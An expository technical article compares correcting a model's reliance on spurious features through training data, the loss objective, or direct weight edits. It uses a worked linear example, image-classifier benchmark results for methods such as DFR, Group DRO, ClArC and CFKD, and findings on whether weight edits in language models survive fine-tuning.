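# Correcting a model's behavior through its data, its training objective or its weights

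## What it means to correct a model through data, objective or weights

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The model combines its input with the weights in a sequence of layers. Each layer computes intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last layer turns these into an output, such as a label, a score or the next word of a text. Training sets the values of the weights. A developer collects inputs with the desired outputs, picks a formula (the loss) that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and runs an algorithm that adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to one weight is that weight's gradient. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm, moves each weight a small step against its gradient, recomputes the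 gradients, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on an already trained model, adjusting either all its weights or a small added set. LoRA, a common version that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them.

This procedure selects for low loss on the examples, which a model can achieve through a shortcut. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier of internet comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Words such as "gay" occur relatively often in comments that human raters labeled toxic, so relying on them lowered the loss. A spurious feature is a part of the input, like these words, that predicts the label in the training data but should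 not influence the answer. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". The training data alone cannot settle what belongs in that category, so any correction has to bring in information from outside. This also applies when a developer wants to change a single fact that the model has learned.

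### The three routes

To correct a model through its data, a developer changes or adds training examples and then trains as usual. The standard way to do this against a spurious feature is counterfactual data augmentation, in which the developer copies examples, changes one feature in each copy and gives the copy the label it should then have. For the comment classifier, the developer would copy every comment containing "gay", replace the word with "straight" and keep the same toxicity label.

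To correct a model through its objective, a developer changes the training loss. The typical tool is an invariance regularizer, an extra loss term that grows when the model responds to a feature it should ignore. The developer multiplies this term by a number called the strength, which sets how much accuracy on the training labels to trade for a given amount of invariance.

Correcting a model through its weights doesn't require training on examples of the new behavior. Instead, someone computes a change to selected weights (a model edit) or inserts a fixed operation on the activations. The second method is included here because it is often equivalent to a weight change. Suppose a layer computes h = Wz from incoming activations z, and a unit vector d represents some feature. Removing the component of h along d gives h − d(dᵀh), which equals (W − ddᵀW)z. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026),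 in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use this equality to write such operations permanently into a model's weights.

The equivalence between shifting activations and changing weights has limits. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive how a small change of each kind affects the gated layers of current language models. To first order, the two effects are similar. But a block in such a model outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is what the layer adds. Reweighting the output of F leaves x unchanged, while a linear operation on the block's output acts on both x and F(x), so each can express functions that the other can't.

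All three routes correct a model by changing its weights, since an augmented dataset or an extra loss term affects the trained model only through its weights. Many different weight changes would give the desired answers on the cases at hand, so it is useful to ask which of them each route selects. Comparisons between routes can mislead, because one route may have had more information about the desired behavior, changed different layers or come at a different stage of training, and any of these differences could determine the result.

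### Three things to measure

Generalization is how far the correction reaches beyond the cases used to make it. A side effect is any unintended change in behavior. Durability is how much of the correction remains after further training. Researchers who edit facts in language models have long measured properties similar to the first two. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists their original metrics, which don't include durability. They are reliability (the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question), generalizability (it also gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased) and locality (its answers to unrelated questions stay the same).

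Garg and colleagues tried three corrections on the comment classifiers, which were small convolutional networks: masking every listed identity word with the same placeholder, counterfactual augmentation, and a penalty on the difference between the model's raw scores for a comment and for a copy with the identity words swapped. Their main measure was the average change in a non-toxic comment's predicted toxicity when one identity word replaces another. Masking and the strongest penalty eliminated or nearly eliminated this change for the 35 words used in the correction, but reduced it only slightly for other identity words. For the 35 words, the change was 0.140 in the uncorrected model, 0.127 after augmentation, 0.002 under the strongest penalty and, by construction, zero with masking. For identity words kept out of the correction, it was 0.091 in the uncorrected model, 0.090 with masking,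 0.087 after augmentation and 0.076 under the strongest penalty.

The side effects were also easy to miss, because the overall quality of the toxicity ranking stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But among comments that mention an identity, the models with the smallest gaps caught fewer of the toxic ones. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected model had caught and the strongly penalized one missed. One author judged that in 27 of them, the identity word mattered to whether the comment was an insult at all, so a model that disregards the word will tend to miss them. Those misses result from how the correction was defined, and any method that carried it out faithfully would share them. The corrected classifiers were not trained any further, so it is unknown whether the correction would survive more training.

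### Where the data and objective routes overlap

Augmentation and an invariance penalty sound like different interventions. For squared loss they overlap exactly. Take an example with label y and its counterfactual copy with the same label, and let a and b be the model's predictions on the two. The average loss over the pair is

½[(a − y)² + (b − y)²] = ((a + b)/2 − y)² + ((a − b)/2)².

(The equation follows from substituting a = m + e and b = m − e, where m is the average of a and b. The cross terms cancel, leaving (m − y)² + e².) The first term on the right is small when the average prediction is correct. The second term, an invariance regularizer, is small when the two predictions agree. A developer who adds the copies and trains as usual therefore implicitly adds a penalty of (a − b)²/4.

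*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar result for any smooth convex loss, not only squared loss, when the model is linear in a fixed set of features and the augmentations change those features only a little. Training on the augmented data is then roughly equivalent to minimizing the ordinary loss on each example's features, averaged over its augmented copies, plus a penalty on how much the output varies among those copies. The curvature of the loss, rather than the developer, sets the weight of that penalty.

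Changing the objective also gives control over the strength of the correction, which can help. In *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, Botev, Bauer and De (2022) trained image classifiers on many cropped and mirrored copies of each picture, with and without an explicit penalty for disagreement among the copies. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, from 75.0% to 75.9%. On the larger ImageNet, it raised one network's accuracy from 79.3% to 80.1% and made its predictions for different copies of a picture more alike. Setting the strength very high lowered accuracy again. The penalty built into augmentation looks even weaker in the comment classifiers, where augmentation hardly changed the gap for listed words, while an explicit penalty at a strength of 0.05 reduced it to 0.071, about half its starting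 size.

A consistency penalty and plain training on augmented data also differ in how many examples they need. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) analyzes this difference for linear regression. The intuition is that the penalty removes the dimensions along which the augmented copies vary, while plain training still has to learn in all of them. The penalty therefore needs fewer examples, even though both methods start from the same pairs.

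### A linear example

A model with two weights is enough to illustrate all of this. The numbers here are exact for unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust feature r equals y plus noise of variance 1. The spurious feature s equals y plus noise of variance 0.25, so it predicts y better in the training data. The model predicts w₁r + w₂s. Least squares, which minimizes the mean squared error, gives the weights (0.17, 0.67), so the model relies mostly on the spurious feature.

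Now the corrections:

- *Data.* Add a copy of every example with the sign of s flipped and the label unchanged, then fit again. The weights become (0.50, 0).
- *Objective.* Keep the original examples and add the penalty E[(f(x) − f(x′))²], where x′ is x with the sign of s flipped, at strength 1. The weights become (0.46, 0.09).
- *Weights.* Set the second weight to zero and leave the first alone. The weights become (0.17, 0).

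To test them, we draw s from a coin toss independent of the label, plus its usual noise, so that s has the same spread as before but carries no information about the label. The table also gives worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. Here, those are the cases where the coin toss disagrees with the label. We take the sign of the model's prediction as its answer.

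| Model | Weights (robust, spurious) | Squared error, original data | Squared error, s uninformative | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | (0.17, 0.67) | 0.17 | 1.28 | 9% |
| Flipped copies added | (0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Penalty, strength 1 | (0.46, 0.09) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 79% |
| Spurious weight zeroed | (0.17, 0) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 84% |

By squared error, the weight route is the worst of the three corrections, at 0.72 against 0.50. By accuracy, it ties with the data route, because 0.17r and 0.50r always have the same sign. The edited model makes the same decisions as the retrained one, but its outputs are too small, because 0.17 was the right weight for r when s contributed most of the prediction. An experiment could therefore show a large difference between the routes or none, depending on the metric.

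The gap in squared error also disappears if the developer removes s and then refits what is left, which gives (0.50, 0) again, so the gap is not inherent to the route. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. If two projections delete the same direction but treat the remainder differently, linear models refitted after each make identical predictions, provided that the refitting adds no extra regularization and the loss has a single minimum. How carefully a projection treats the remainder matters when nobody retrains what comes after it, as is usual with large language models.

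The penalty leaves a weight of 0.09 on s, while augmentation drives that weight to zero even though it contains a weaker penalty. With strength λ, the leftover weight is 1/(1.5 + 10λ), which is 0.01 at λ = 10 and 0.25 at λ = 1/4, the strength in the identity above. The methods differ because of the label loss. With flipped copies in the data, s cancels out of the average prediction (a + b)/2, so a weight on s no longer improves the fit and any penalty removes it. When the label loss covers only the original examples, s still improves the fit and the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

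That cancellation depends on the flips being exact. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyze a similar example where the copies change the robust features and flip the label. Complete edits recover the robust model there too, but edits that miss some of the robust features can leave the model worse than no augmentation would. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, study copies that only weaken the spurious feature. In their example, the training input contains the label itself as a spurious feature, and each copy contains half the label plus some noise. The ideal weights are (1, 0). With the variances they simulate, their formula for training on originals and copies gives about (0.48, 0.70), and more data doesn't help. If the objective also penalizes the difference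 in loss between original and copy, the weights approach (1, 0) as the penalty grows without limit. Changing the data is therefore enough when the copies remove the spurious correlation completely, and a penalty in the objective can compensate when they only weaken it.

### Side effects of aiming slightly off

Zeroing the second weight required the developer to know exactly which direction represents the spurious feature. In a network with thousands of activations per layer, the developer has to estimate that direction from data. Suppose the estimate in the example is (0.6, 0.8) when the true direction is (0, 1). Projecting the original weights off the estimated direction gives (−0.21, 0.16). The robust feature now counts against the right answer, the model still relies partly on the spurious one, and the squared error when s is uninformative is 1.55, which is worse than before the correction.

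A reasonable method can produce an error of that size here. The covariances of r and s with the spurious feature are 1 and 1.25, which scale to the unit vector (0.62, 0.78). A search for the direction that varies with the spurious feature will therefore find a slanted one, because the robust feature varies with it too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a version of this for the common practice of training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the unwanted concept and then projecting out the direction it uses. Even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect detection, the probe can put weight on features of the main task, as long as those features separate the hardest cases. In the paper's example, a profession classifier used no gender information until the projection mixed some in. Repeating the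 projection many times can destroy the whole representation.

Refitting after the slanted projection helps only partly. It gives weights of (0.21, −0.16), which restores the sign of the robust weight. But the squared error on the original data is 0.95, compared with 1 for a model that always answers zero, because deleting the direction also removed most of the useful information.

Changing the objective can lead to the same mistake. Veitch and colleagues derive penalties that require only the spurious feature's value for each training example, not counterfactual pairs. The right penalty depends on how the data were generated. If the label causes the features, as in the linear example, the prediction should be independent of the spurious feature among examples with the same label. In some other settings, the prediction should be independent of the spurious feature across all examples. Imposing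 this second condition on the linear example forces the prediction to be uncorrelated with s, which rules out using r in the normal way because r and s are correlated through y. The best weights that meet the condition are (0.17, −0.13), with an error of 0.97 on the original data, which is very nearly the result of the slanted projection.

Removing a spurious feature can harm a model even when the removal affects nothing else. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an example with two legitimate features, a target of 2z₁ + 2z₂ and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the model learns the smallest weights that fit it perfectly, as gradient descent tends to. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which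 gives z₂ an effective weight of α. If α is near 2, removing s raises the error, because s was making up for the lack of training data on z₂. The paper also reports that removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, a lipstick classifier became less robust to earrings when hair color was removed. Large networks have more weights than their data can determine, so these harms are possible whether the correction is made through the data, the objective or the weights.

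### What further training undoes

All three corrected models in the table return to (0.17, 0.67) when they are trained again on the original data, with no flipped copies and no penalty. The loss has a single lowest point, so training ends there regardless of where it starts.

The choice of correction does affect how quickly the spurious weight returns. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the first gradient on that weight is 0.83 in size after zeroing, 0.50 after augmentation and 0.43 after the penalty. The gradient is largest in the edited model because its robust weight is still too small, which leaves more error that s can reduce. With very small steps, the edited model's spurious weight is halfway back in about two thirds of the time that the augmented model takes. Augmentation is therefore more durable than zeroing over the first few steps of later training. If the developer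 kept the flipped copies in that training, the augmented model's spurious weight would not return at all.

One way of correcting the weights survives further training. If a frozen projection removes s before it reaches the trainable weights, the gradient on the spurious weight stays at zero. Further training then only raises the robust weight from 0.17 to 0.50, which improves the model. The correction lasts because the projection is frozen. Writing the same projection into trainable weights produces the zeroed model, and further training undoes that correction as it does the others.

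This example may not fully carry over to deep networks, where the old behavior can return in many ways, not only through the weight that the correction changed. Glass and colleagues tested this on five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they estimated a direction d associated with brief answers and strengthened it in the weights, replacing W with W + a·ddᵀW, with a chosen strength a. The average length of answers to requests for a brief summary fell from 107.8 tokens (word pieces) to 60.7. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a general collection of instructions and answers. Three Llama models stayed brief. In a fourth model, SOLAR-10.7B, the edit had cut the average from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, and fine-tuning raised it back to 128.2.

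The edit itself was still in the weights. Glass and colleagues found that, in the brevity runs with this kind of fine-tuning, the strength of the weights along d never moved more than 0.1% of the way back toward its value before the edit. The answers had grown long again by some other path, which the researchers did not trace. So in a deep network an edit can survive after its effect has gone, and only tests of behavior can show whether the effect remains. For the same reason, a frozen projection may protect less in such a network than it does with two weights, if other parts of the network can supply what it removes. Glass and colleagues also had no models that had learned brevity from examples, so their results don't show whether a trained correction would have lasted any longer in SOLAR than the edit did.

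## Image classifiers that rely on an artefact

In image classification, the spurious feature is often an artefact of how people produced or collected the pictures, such as a watermark, a scanner's color cast or a band-aid that appears only beside harmless skin lesions. Researchers call a classifier that relies on one a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied five corrections to the same biased classifiers, including at least one each that changes the data, the training objective and the weights. Bender had helped develop one of the five, CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of that method.

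### Nine datasets with very few exceptions

Every dataset has two classes and one designated artefact with two values, which makes four groups. The simplest, Squares, consists of synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the artefact. Two datasets use celebrity photographs. In CelebA Smiling, the artefact is the opacity of an added watermark, and in CelebA Blond, where the task is to recognize blond hair, it is the person's gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, and a color cast reveals which of two hospitals each image came from. In Follicles, the classifier has to identify the maturation stage of ovarian follicles by their cell layers, and the artefact is the follicle's size.

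Delzer and Bender drew two samples of 1,000 images from each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric sample, the artefact matches the label in 98% of the images of each class, so two groups have only 10 images each. In the asymmetric sample, only one class is skewed this way and the other contains both values of the artefact equally often, so only one group has 10 images. They put 8 images from each of these small groups into the training set and 2 into the validation set, which is used to choose settings. Follicles is too small to sample this way, so they used all 1,507 of its images, of which the smallest group makes up about 8%.

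They then trained one ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, on each sample. On symmetric Squares, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 exceptions, which it had evidently memorized. On a test set with groups of equal size, its average group accuracy (the mean over the four groups) was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. A classifier that used only the background would score about the same.

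### The five corrections

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) corrects the model through its data. The developer assembles a set with the same number of images from each group, freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on the set. This should work if the earlier layers already compute the real feature and the last layer gives it too little weight. The smallest group limits the size of the set, which here was 32 images (8 per group), except on Follicles, where it was 372.

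Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) also takes the data route, but it creates new images:

1. An image generator alters each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who can be a human expert or another model, judges whether the altered picture really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, for example because only the watermark became darker, the picture joins the training data with its original label. Otherwise the developer discards it.
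4. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual data augmentation in which the classifier's errors determine what changes in the pictures, so nobody has to name the artefact in advance. Bender, Delzer and colleagues choose which version of the classifier to keep by its feedback accuracy, the share of altered pictures that a teacher accepts as real changes of class. In the comparison, Delzer and Bender generated four altered pictures per image and retrained only the last layer. Their teacher was an "oracle", a classifier they had trained on data with equal groups.

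Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) changes the training objective and retrains every layer. It replaces the average loss over all images with a weighted sum of each group's average loss, and a group's weight grows while its loss is high. A group of 8 images can therefore count for more than a group of 392. A large network can reduce the loss on 8 images by memorizing them, so the method also needs strong weight decay, which penalizes large network weights.

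The last two methods belong to a family called class artifact compensation (ClArC), and both need a direction that represents the artefact. Let a be the activations at some layer, and let v be a unit vector along which they move when the artefact appears. This v is a concept activation vector. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, proposed projective ClArC (P-ClArC), which inserts a fixed operation after that layer:

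h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where z is the average activation of images without the artefact. Multiplying by vᵀ gives vᵀh(a) = vᵀz for every image, so later layers can no longer use differences along v. This is the weight route, though Delzer and Bender also retrained the later layers afterwards.

Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, uses the same v in the objective. It leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the later layers with the loss

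L = L_label + λ(∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)².

f(a) is the vector of class scores that the later layers compute from a, m selects which classes to correct, and λ is the regularization strength. The expression in parentheses is the slope of the selected scores along v. Squaring it gives an invariance regularizer that needs no pairs of images, because the slope measures how much the scores would change if the image had slightly more of the artefact.

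### Estimating the direction

The vector v can be either the weights of a linear probe trained to detect the artefact or the pattern vector cov(a, q)/var(q), where a is the activation and q is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others. Because q is binary, the pattern vector equals the mean activation with the artefact minus the mean activation without it.

Delzer and Bender computed both kinds within a single class, which helps avoid the slanted direction seen in the previous section's linear example. Holding the label fixed removes the slant completely in that example, because the two features vary independently within a class.

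The pattern vector usually estimates the shift better than a probe's weights do, because the weights also have to cancel noise that the activations share and so can point far away from the shift. Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to images and measured how the activations moved. In a VGG-16 network, the pattern vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while the probe weights stayed below 0.6. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of the estimate also depends on the images used to compute it. For a green box inserted into synthetic pictures of birds, the pattern vector's average similarity to the change in single images was 0.82 when they computed it from pairs of images with and without the box, and 0.56 when they used ordinary images from the dataset. For the probe weights, the figures were 0.10 and 0.04.

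Delzer and Bender had no such pairs, and they often had only 8 images to average on one side of the difference. Averaging 8 noisy vectors leaves about a third of the noise of a single vector (1/√8 ≈ 0.35) in every coordinate.

### The results

Each table cell gives average group accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent. The four methods that need group labels used the true labels.

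| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
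| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
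| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD has the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead over RR-ClArC in worst-group accuracy is only about three points, and Group DRO matches P-ClArC on that measure. The ranking is nearly reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where DFR comes first. CFKD does not improve average group accuracy there, and its worst-group accuracy falls from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered images but could not find the cause, partly because judging whether generated tissue looks cancerous takes expertise.

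### Whether the ranking reflects the route

The methods with the best and worst average results both correct the model through its data and retrain only the last layer, so neither choice can explain the gap between them, which is the largest in the table. The two methods that change the training objective also have very different results, and correction through the weights falls between them.

DFR and CFKD differ in the data they supply. On most datasets, the classifier labeled all 32 of DFR's images correctly before the correction began, because they came from its training set. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label, so images that the classifier already fits hardly change the weights. CFKD could draw on up to 3,200 altered training images, and it kept those on which the classifier and the teacher disagreed. On Squares,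 CFKD reached 94.5% by retraining the last layer, as DFR does, so the activations that feed that layer must contain the real feature in usable form. This counts against Delzer and Bender's suggestion that DFR may do badly on Squares partly because the last layer is the wrong place to correct such simple features.

The results on Follicles support this explanation. DFR had 372 images there, and the classifier got only 81.6% of them right before DFR was applied. DFR finished 1.2 points behind CFKD, compared with an average of 17 points across the other eight datasets. Follicles also has a weaker correlation, so the number of images may not be the only reason for the smaller gap. DFR's developers recommend using images that the classifier has not seen in training, but Delzer and Bender ruled this out so that all methods would start with the same data.

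However, CFKD received much more information about the desired behavior than DFR did. Its image generator learned only from the biased sample, but its oracle had learned from balanced data, and CFKD could query it about thousands of pictures. The oracle stands in for a human expert, which is a reasonable assumption about practice. But a comparison of routes would have to give the other methods the oracle's judgments too, for instance by letting DFR or Group DRO train on the same labeled pictures.

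Group DRO was at a disadvantage because developers normally use it to train a network from the start, and here it was applied to networks that had already mostly memorized their exceptions. Reweighting the groups has little effect when the loss is close to zero in all of them.

The methods also differed in how the researchers chose the final version of each classifier. For every method except CFKD, they picked the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a minority group, a single image changes that average by 12.5 points. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings to search over, so some versions will classify both images correctly by luck. CFKD's feedback accuracy avoided this problem because it used altered copies of all the validation images.

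The resulting noise is large. On symmetric Squares, replacing the true group labels with almost identical inferred ones raised RR-ClArC's score from 79.6% to 86.8%. On asymmetric Squares, a similar replacement lowered P-ClArC's score from 85.2% to 76.2%. RR-ClArC leads P-ClArC by an average of 3.7 points, which is smaller than either change. Delzer and Bender also trained only one starting classifier per dataset. CFKD's lead on symmetric Squares is probably too large to be explained by this noise.

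### The same annotations through two routes

An earlier experiment comes closer to giving both methods the same information. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) started from human annotations of where the animal or object is in each picture. To correct the classifier through its objective, they penalized its sensitivity to pixels outside that region. To correct it through its data, they used the annotations to make two kinds of new images. One kind keeps the object and its label but replaces the background. The other removes the object, fills the hole and is labeled "not this class".

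They tested both on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training pictures show water birds on water backgrounds or land birds on land backgrounds. On test pictures with the backgrounds swapped, the uncorrected classifier scored 76.1%, and the penalty raised this to 77.6%. Replacing backgrounds with random noise gave 80.7%, and removing the birds with an inpainting network gave 85.6%. Using both kinds of images gave 89.6%, and adding the penalty raised this to 90.6%.

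Changing the data clearly works best here, but the inpainting network had been trained on the much larger ImageNet, so it brought in outside information. The noise backgrounds added no such information, and they beat the penalty by only about three points. With only two classes, labeling an image "not a water bird" also amounts to labeling it "land bird". Training on empty water with that label pushes the classifier to treat water as evidence against water birds, not just to ignore it. That may be why removing the birds lowered accuracy on matching backgrounds from 98.4% to 95.2%.

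The advantage also depends on the dataset. On photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, the uncorrected classifier scored 70.2, the one trained with the penalty scored 72.2, and the one trained with the best single kind of new image scored 71.9. With three training runs each, the difference between the last two is within the noise. Combining the penalty with images from which the animals had been removed gave 74.0, so the two methods were partly complementary.

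Invariant risk minimization (IRM) changes the training objective and needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, in which the artefact's relation to the label differs. In its common form, it multiplies all the classifier's outputs by a single factor and penalizes the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to that factor, measured where the factor is 1. If the classifier relies on a color cast that is more reliable in one hospital than in another, larger outputs would lower the loss in the first and smaller outputs would lower it in the second, so at least one slope is not zero. Delzer and Bender did not test IRM, but they describe the results of corrections of this general kind on independent benchmarks as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating current methods. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also notes that details of implementation and fine-tuning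 can change which method appears more robust.

### When nobody has labeled the groups

DFR, Group DRO and both ClArC methods require labels that mark which images contain the artefact. To see what happens when these labels are unavailable, Delzer and Bender inferred them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy computes a heatmap of how much each part contributed to the classifier's answer. It then clusters similar heatmaps, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one way of reaching an answer.

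SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets, and for most of those five the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand. On CelebA Blond, the images often clustered by background color instead of gender. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there.

On average over the five datasets, the inferred labels lowered average group accuracy from 69.6% to 65.7% for DFR, from 71.0% to 70.2% for Group DRO, from 77.6% to 74.3% for P-ClArC and from 79.1% to 75.8% for RR-ClArC. CFKD, which uses no group labels, averaged 85.0% on the same datasets. The methods rank in the same order with or without the inferred labels.

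Some data methods, such as DFR, need group labels, and at least one objective method does not. That method, described in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), learns to detect shortcuts in a trained model's activations from a varied set of probe images, then retrains the model with a loss that favors invariance to the shortcuts it detected.

### When the artefact and the real feature overlap

P-ClArC leaves the activations of clean images unchanged only if they do not vary along v. Suppose a unit vector u represents the real feature and uᵀv = c. The projection turns u into u − cv, so a later layer that responds to activations along u receives only 1 − c² of the original signal, or 36% when c = 0.8.

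Bareeva and colleagues measured this damage on synthetic bird images with ten classes and ten artefacts, all of which occurred only in one class. Projecting out all ten directions reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing. On photographs of skin lesions with three natural artefacts, including band-aids and light reflections, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 61.0%.

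Their remedy applies the projection conditionally. The network first processes the image as usual. If it predicts a class associated with an artefact, or if a detector finds the artefact in the activations, the later layers run again with the projection applied. Requiring both conditions restored clean accuracy to 93.3% on the birds and 83.0% on the skin lesions.

High accuracy on clean images can also mean that the correction was rarely applied. In a test where a green box made a VGG-16 network give the wrong answer, accuracy on images with the box was 27.3% both without correction and with the conditional projection. The unconditional projection did not help either. On skin images that all had an added reflection, the same type of network scored 20.1% uncorrected, 56.8% with the projection always on and 27.4% with both conditions. In a ResNet-18, by contrast, the conditional projection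 raised accuracy on images with the green box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered it by about one point on clean images.

Much of the damage seems to come from leaving the later layers unchanged. Neither Bareeva and colleagues nor Dreyer and colleagues retrained the network after projecting. Dreyer and colleagues tested three kinds of network on four datasets, and RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on images with the artefact in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. The average margin was 15.7 points overall and 7.0 points for ResNet-18. Delzer and Bender retrained the later layers after both methods and found an average difference of 3.7 points. The datasets and measures differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the linear example, where refitting after the edit closed the gap between the routes.

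The harm a correction does also depends on how many classes it covers. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of a fish, the tench, so that networks learned to associate timestamps with that class. The projection method P-ClArC then made a VGG-16 worse at recognizing classes such as digital clocks, for which digits are real evidence. RR-ClArC avoided this when its penalty covered only the tench class, but did about as much harm as P-ClArC when the penalty covered all classes. Its advantage therefore came from targeting one class, and a projection can be targeted in a similar way by making it conditional on the predicted class.

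### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Each of Delzer and Bender's datasets has a single designated artefact, so their measures could not show whether a correction made the classifier worse in some other respect. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes the case of several artefacts, using a linear model trained on images in which some of them are randomized. Earlier researchers had found that mitigating one shortcut seemed to amplify another, a problem they named Whac-a-Mole.

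In this model, a feature that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images contributes log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the decision. The contribution is positive when the feature points to the right class and negative when it points to the wrong one. Suppose the real feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and a nearby object 80%. Their contributions then have sizes 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. In an image where only the background points to the wrong class, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.65, and the classifier is right. If a developer removes the classifier's reliance on the object, the total falls to −0.74 and the classifier is wrong.

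The weights on the real feature and the background have not changed. The group failed because the object had happened to favour the correct answer and no longer contributes. The total for the group where both artefacts mislead rose from −2.13 to −0.74, and Alavi proves that in this model covering more artefacts never lowers worst-group accuracy. If the developer removes the background first instead, the lowest total is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, and the classifier gets every group right even though it still uses the object.

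Alavi checked 19,200 combinations of artefacts and groups in simulations of this model, and accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of them. Accuracy also changed in the predicted directions for deep networks on synthetic and real images.

The theory also covers accepted edits that reversed the real feature but kept the old label. In the example, the classifier's worst group fails once these exceed 12.5% of accepted edits if only the background is covered, or 50% if both artefacts are. The teacher in CFKD can make this mistake by judging that a picture still shows healthy tissue when the generator has added signs of cancer. Nobody has checked whether this happened on asymmetric Camelyon17.

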